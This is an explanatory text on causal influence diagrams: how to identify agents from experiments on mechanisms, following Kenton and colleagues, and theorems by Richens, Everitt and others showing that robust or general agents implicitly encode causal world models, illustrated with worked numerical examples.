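Such a model can also speed up learning. Schulte and Poupart describe work by Sun and colleagues (2024), who used hindsight to calculate which state would have followed a different action. Adding these imagined transitions to the real ones helped agents learn good policies sooner.

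### Finding the decisions

A table of frequencies doesn't show which variables are decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test based on the idea that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change if the pipe became wider, so it isn't an agent.

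To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues give each variable V an extra parent, the mechanism variable Ṽ, which determines how V depends on its other parents. The mechanism variable is a probability table for a chance node and the agent's decision rule for a decision. Arrows can also connect mechanism variables, and an arrow into a decision's mechanism shows that the agent would adapt its rule to a change in the mechanism where the arrow starts.

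In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). Because of ice, its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is D → X → U.

| p | q | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
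|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

Changing either p or q can change the mouse's rule, so the mechanised graph has the arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃.

The mouse must find out about a change before it can adapt, so an intervention on a mechanism lasts for many rounds to give the mouse time to learn. An intervention on an ordinary variable, such as moving the mouse once after it has chosen, affects only a single round and leaves the mouse's rule unchanged.

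The result of the test depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. If someone turns a heater into a cooler, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning system together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

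### From experiments to a diagram

Both X̃ and Ũ have arrows to the mouse's decision rule, but the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a way to get it. The experimenter can tell these two cases apart by making a variable's children stop responding to it. If position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice. The mouse still adapts to changes in Ũ, because U has no children to disconnect.

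Kenton and colleagues call an arrow W̃ → Ṽ terminal if it passes two tests:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects its children.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects its children.

Ũ → D̃ is terminal. The mouse would ignore the location of the cheese if its choice no longer affected where it ended up.

Algorithm 1 recovers the mechanised graph. For each ordered pair of variables W and V, the experimenter fixes everything except V and then changes only W. If V's distribution changes under at least one setting of the other variables, the algorithm adds an arrow W → V. The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. The algorithm then applies the two tests to find the terminal arrows.

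Algorithm 2 turns the result into an influence diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The algorithm keeps the arrows between the ordinary variables and removes the mechanisms.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Every agent must have at least one decision that affects its utility, and separate agents can't share a utility. Agents must respond optimally, even in situations that never occur, and must break ties the same way each time. Only decisions can have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. Finally, the experimenter must be able to replace the mechanism of any node with any deterministic function of its parents.

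To use this procedure, the experimenter must choose the variables, be able to measure and set both the variables and their mechanisms, and ensure that the agent learns about every change. Measuring a decision rule exactly would take infinitely many rounds. Such experiments are most practical in software simulations. For people or large institutions, the procedure is more useful as a thought experiment that helps a modeller check a proposed diagram.

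If a human and a robot share a goal, the procedure incorrectly identifies them as a single agent. It also incorrectly labels a decision as a chance node if the decision can benefit the agent only by changing another agent's decision rule.

The choice of variables can also change the nodes' types. If the experimenter leaves out the variable for whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse's position becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues accept that labels such as "decision" and "utility" are meaningful only relative to a set of variables.

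### Minimal mechanised graphs

A decision rule doesn't have to respond to every mechanism. A minimal mechanised graph includes an arrow to a decision rule from another mechanism only if that mechanism can affect which rule is best. Algorithm 3 of Kenton and colleagues builds this kind of graph from an influence diagram, using Koller and Milch's s-reachability test.

For a variable V and a decision D, the test adds an extra parent V̂ to V. The graph keeps the arrow Ṽ → D̃ if

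V̂ is d-connected to the agent's utilities that descend from D, given D and its observations

The solubility test from earlier uses the same idea, but only for the rules of other decisions.

For example, the manager decides whether to send an employee to the doctor. Each visit subtracts 4 points, and adds 30 if the employee is ill. If the manager can't tell who is ill, the best rule is to send everyone when more than about 13% of employees are ill, and otherwise to send nobody. If the manager can tell, the best rule is to send exactly those who are ill, however common the illness is.

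| Mechanism | Arrow to the manager's rule if illness is hidden | Arrow if the manager sees illness |
|---|---|---|
| How common illness is | Yes | No |
| How a visit affects recovery | Yes | Yes |
| How many points each outcome is worth | Yes | Yes |

Adding an information link therefore removes an arrow between mechanisms. The example also shows why agents must respond optimally even in situations that never occur. If nobody were ever ill, all rules for ill employees would be equally good in practice, and the manager's rule could change for no reason.

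Under their five assumptions, Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithm 1 finds exactly the arrows into decision rules that pass this test. The graph needs each of these arrows, because in at least one model of the graph the best decision rule changes with the mechanism the arrow starts from. They also prove that applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 returns the original influence diagram.

### Mistakes that the mechanisms reveal

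An influence diagram has no arrows between the mechanisms of its chance and utility nodes, and this can make an incentive analysis misleading. Kenton and colleagues discuss the redesigned recommender, whose graph has no path from the user's later opinion to the reward. If developers trained its click-prediction model on ordinary records, changing how people react to posts would also change the model's predictions. The mechanised graph then has the path

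how users react → how the model predicts clicks → what the recommender shows

As calculated earlier, the recommender would then show the polarising post. If such posts made 20% of users emotional instead of 60%, their predicted click rate would fall from 0.54 to 0.38, below the neutral post's 0.43, and the recommender would switch to the neutral post. It therefore adapts to its influence on people's opinions, although the influence diagram shows no incentive to control them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical incentive tests are reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

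Another mistake is to overlook an agent. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Together they try to obtain high rewards, but the critic's own utility is the accuracy of its prediction for the chosen action. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the incentive test detects no incentive to control the environment, because neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from the critic's prediction to its accuracy.

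The procedure finds that the actor's rule also adapts, so the correct diagram has two agents and the single-agent incentive tests don't apply to it. A simpler diagram that combines the actor and critic into one agent correctly shows an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward.

Many general methods of learning causal graphs assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the data come from a system that contains agents, such as a society or a program during training, because the agents' decision rules adapt to changes in other mechanisms.

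### What an agent's choices reveal about its environment

Changes in an agent's policy can also reveal facts about its environment. The central theorem of *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an observer who knows how an agent would respond to enough changes in its environment can reconstruct the causal graph.

The theorem concerns diagrams with one decision and one utility node, where the decision affects the utility without changing any of the utility's other causes. Predicting an applicant's grade is an example, because the prediction doesn't affect the grade. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the utility function and that the variables include every common cause of any two of them, though the agent doesn't have to observe every variable. It also assumes that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise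 the agent could ignore them.

Richens and Everitt consider local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by fixing it, adding a constant to it or swapping 0 and 1. This restriction matters because a more general intervention might presuppose the arrows that the observer wants to find. They also allow mixtures, which apply one of several local interventions at random with given probabilities, and changes that hide some of the agent's observations.

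Theorem 1 states that, for almost all such diagrams,

the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the joint distribution of all ancestors of the utility

The proof looks for mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing a hidden bit Y, which may depend on another hidden bit X. The observer doesn't know the probabilities but can ask the agent what it would guess after any given intervention. If Y is normally 1 with probability θ, and the intervention sets Y to 0 in a fraction r of cases, the probability that Y is 1 becomes (1 − r)θ. The agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 when this equals 0.5, so

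θ = 0.5 / (1 − r)

The observer can repeat this after also fixing X.

| Intervention on X | Value of r at which the agent switches | Probability that Y would be 1 if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Set X to 0 | 0.167 | 0.6 |
| Set X to 1 | 0.444 | 0.9 |

Setting X changes the probability of Y, so X is a cause of Y. The first row is an average of the other two, weighted by the probability of each value of X, so X must be 1 with probability 2/3. If the arrow ran from Y to X, all three rows would give 0.8. The observer has found both the arrow and the probabilities from the agent's guesses alone.

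The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition for larger graphs. To control its utility under many changes, an agent must take account of how the utility's parents affect it, how their own parents affect them, and so on through everything upstream of the utility.

The theorem matters for programs that must adapt to new conditions. In the doctor example, a program that predicts illness from visits should predict "ill" for a visitor if people choose whether to go, but "healthy" if a new rule sends everyone. It can adapt correctly only if it encodes the direction of the arrow between illness and visit, which the original records don't show.

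### Exceptions and approximate agents

"Almost all" means the exceptions have measure zero in the space of possible probabilities and utilities, so a model with randomly chosen numbers has probability zero of being an exception. In an example by Richens and Everitt, X affects only how widely Y varies around zero, and the utility is D + Y. Changing X never changes the expected utility, so the agent's decisions can't reveal X's effect on Y.

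Models that people design can be exceptions more often than this suggests. Suppose the agent that guesses the bit also receives 10 points on sunny days, whatever it guesses. The weather is an ancestor of the utility but never affects the best guess, so the agent's policies can't show how often the sun shines. This case is exceptional because the bonus must be exactly the same for both guesses, but modellers create such cases whenever they add a separate reward that doesn't depend on the decision.

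Real agents also make mistakes. An agent's regret is the difference between the best attainable expected utility and the expected utility of its policy. By Theorem 2, if the regret is at most δ after every intervention, the observer can recover an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The reconstructed graph may leave out weak arrows.

In the example above, suppose δ = 0.05. When X is left alone, the agent might switch its guess at any r between about 0.34 and 0.41, because the two guesses are then almost equally good. The observer's estimate of θ would then lie between 0.76 and 0.84 instead of exactly at 0.8. If setting X changed the true probability only from 0.79 to 0.81, the observer could miss the arrow because of these errors.

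Richens and Everitt also prove a converse. Anyone with the correct causal model can calculate optimal policies after any soft intervention, and small errors in the model lead to small regret. A good causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for this kind of adaptation.

### Decisions that affect the environment

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover the mouse, whose decision affects its utility by changing its position. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents that affect their environment, such as an industrial robot that moves around and transforms products. "Mediation" means that the decision acts through other variables. They give an algorithm that recovers causal knowledge from optimal policies and can use arrows the observer already knows. They demonstrate it in single-agent and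 multi-agent environments. Their causal POMDPs, described earlier, also represent changes as interventions.

The mouse shows why mediation makes the problem harder. The advantage of going right over going left is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

As long as p is above 0.5, the mouse goes right whenever the cheese is more likely to be on the right, so it makes the same choices whether p is 0.75 or 0.95. Local interventions on the mouse's position or the cheese's location don't help determine p, because the factor (2p − 1) multiplies the advantage of one direction over the other in every case. We can therefore tell from the mouse's choices whether the ice usually reverses the mouse's direction, but not exactly how slippery the ice is.

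If the effort of going right lost the mouse 0.2 points, its choices would be more informative. With p = 0.75, it would go right only if the chance of cheese there was above 0.7. With p = 0.95, the threshold would be about 0.61. A theorem stating that every probability can be recovered must therefore exclude problems like the original mouse example, or allow other kinds of intervention.

### Agents with many goals

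An observer can also change the agent's goal instead of the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents in fully observed Markov environments. These agents can pursue many simple goals, such as steering the environment into a particular state. The paper proves that if an agent's regret stays within a bound for a sufficiently diverse set of goals, its policy contains an accurate predictive model of the environment.

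They compare this with two familiar problems. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and a policy. Their result recovers the model from a policy and its goals.

An agent's choice between goals can reveal probabilities. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed 70% of the time. Before making ten attempts, it must choose between two goals: at least k successes, or fewer than k. If it picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, it chooses "at least k" when k is 7, because the chance of at least seven successes is about 65%. It chooses "fewer than k" when k is 8, because the chance of at least eight is only 38%. An observer who sees this switch can conclude that the success rate is between about 65% and 74%, and repeating the exercise with more than ten attempts would narrow that range.

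The two theorems use "world model" in different senses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that the term remains ambiguous. In the 2025 theorem, the model predicts how states change after each action. In the 2024 theorem, the recovered model is a causal graph that can include variables the agent never sees.

### Behaviour and internal structure

Richens and colleagues describe the agent's policy as encoding the information needed to simulate the environment. Someone who could ask enough questions about the agent's choices could therefore reconstruct a model of the environment. The agent need not have a separate component that stores a graph or simulates the future.

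The agent that guesses a hidden bit could remember only the three switching points 0.375, 0.167 and 0.444. For each intervention in the table, it would compare r with the matching switching point and always make the best guess. An observer could reconstruct the arrow X → Y from its behaviour, but nothing inside the agent would have to correspond to X, Y or an arrow. Another agent might store the full graph and calculate each guess. Because both agents make the same choices, the method would recover the same model from each.

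The theorems also don't show when the agent acquired the information. Developers could retrain a program from scratch after each change to its environment. The resulting collection of policies would reveal the causal graph, even if no single policy did. In that case, the causal information would have come from the new training data, and the original program might not have contained it.

The conclusions also depend on good performance across a very wide range of changes or goals. A system that performs well in ten new environments may rely on patterns that happen to hold in all ten. To find out whether a system uses an internal causal model, researchers would have to examine the system's internal state. For example, they could alter the part that seems to represent X and check whether the system's decisions change as the causal model predicts.
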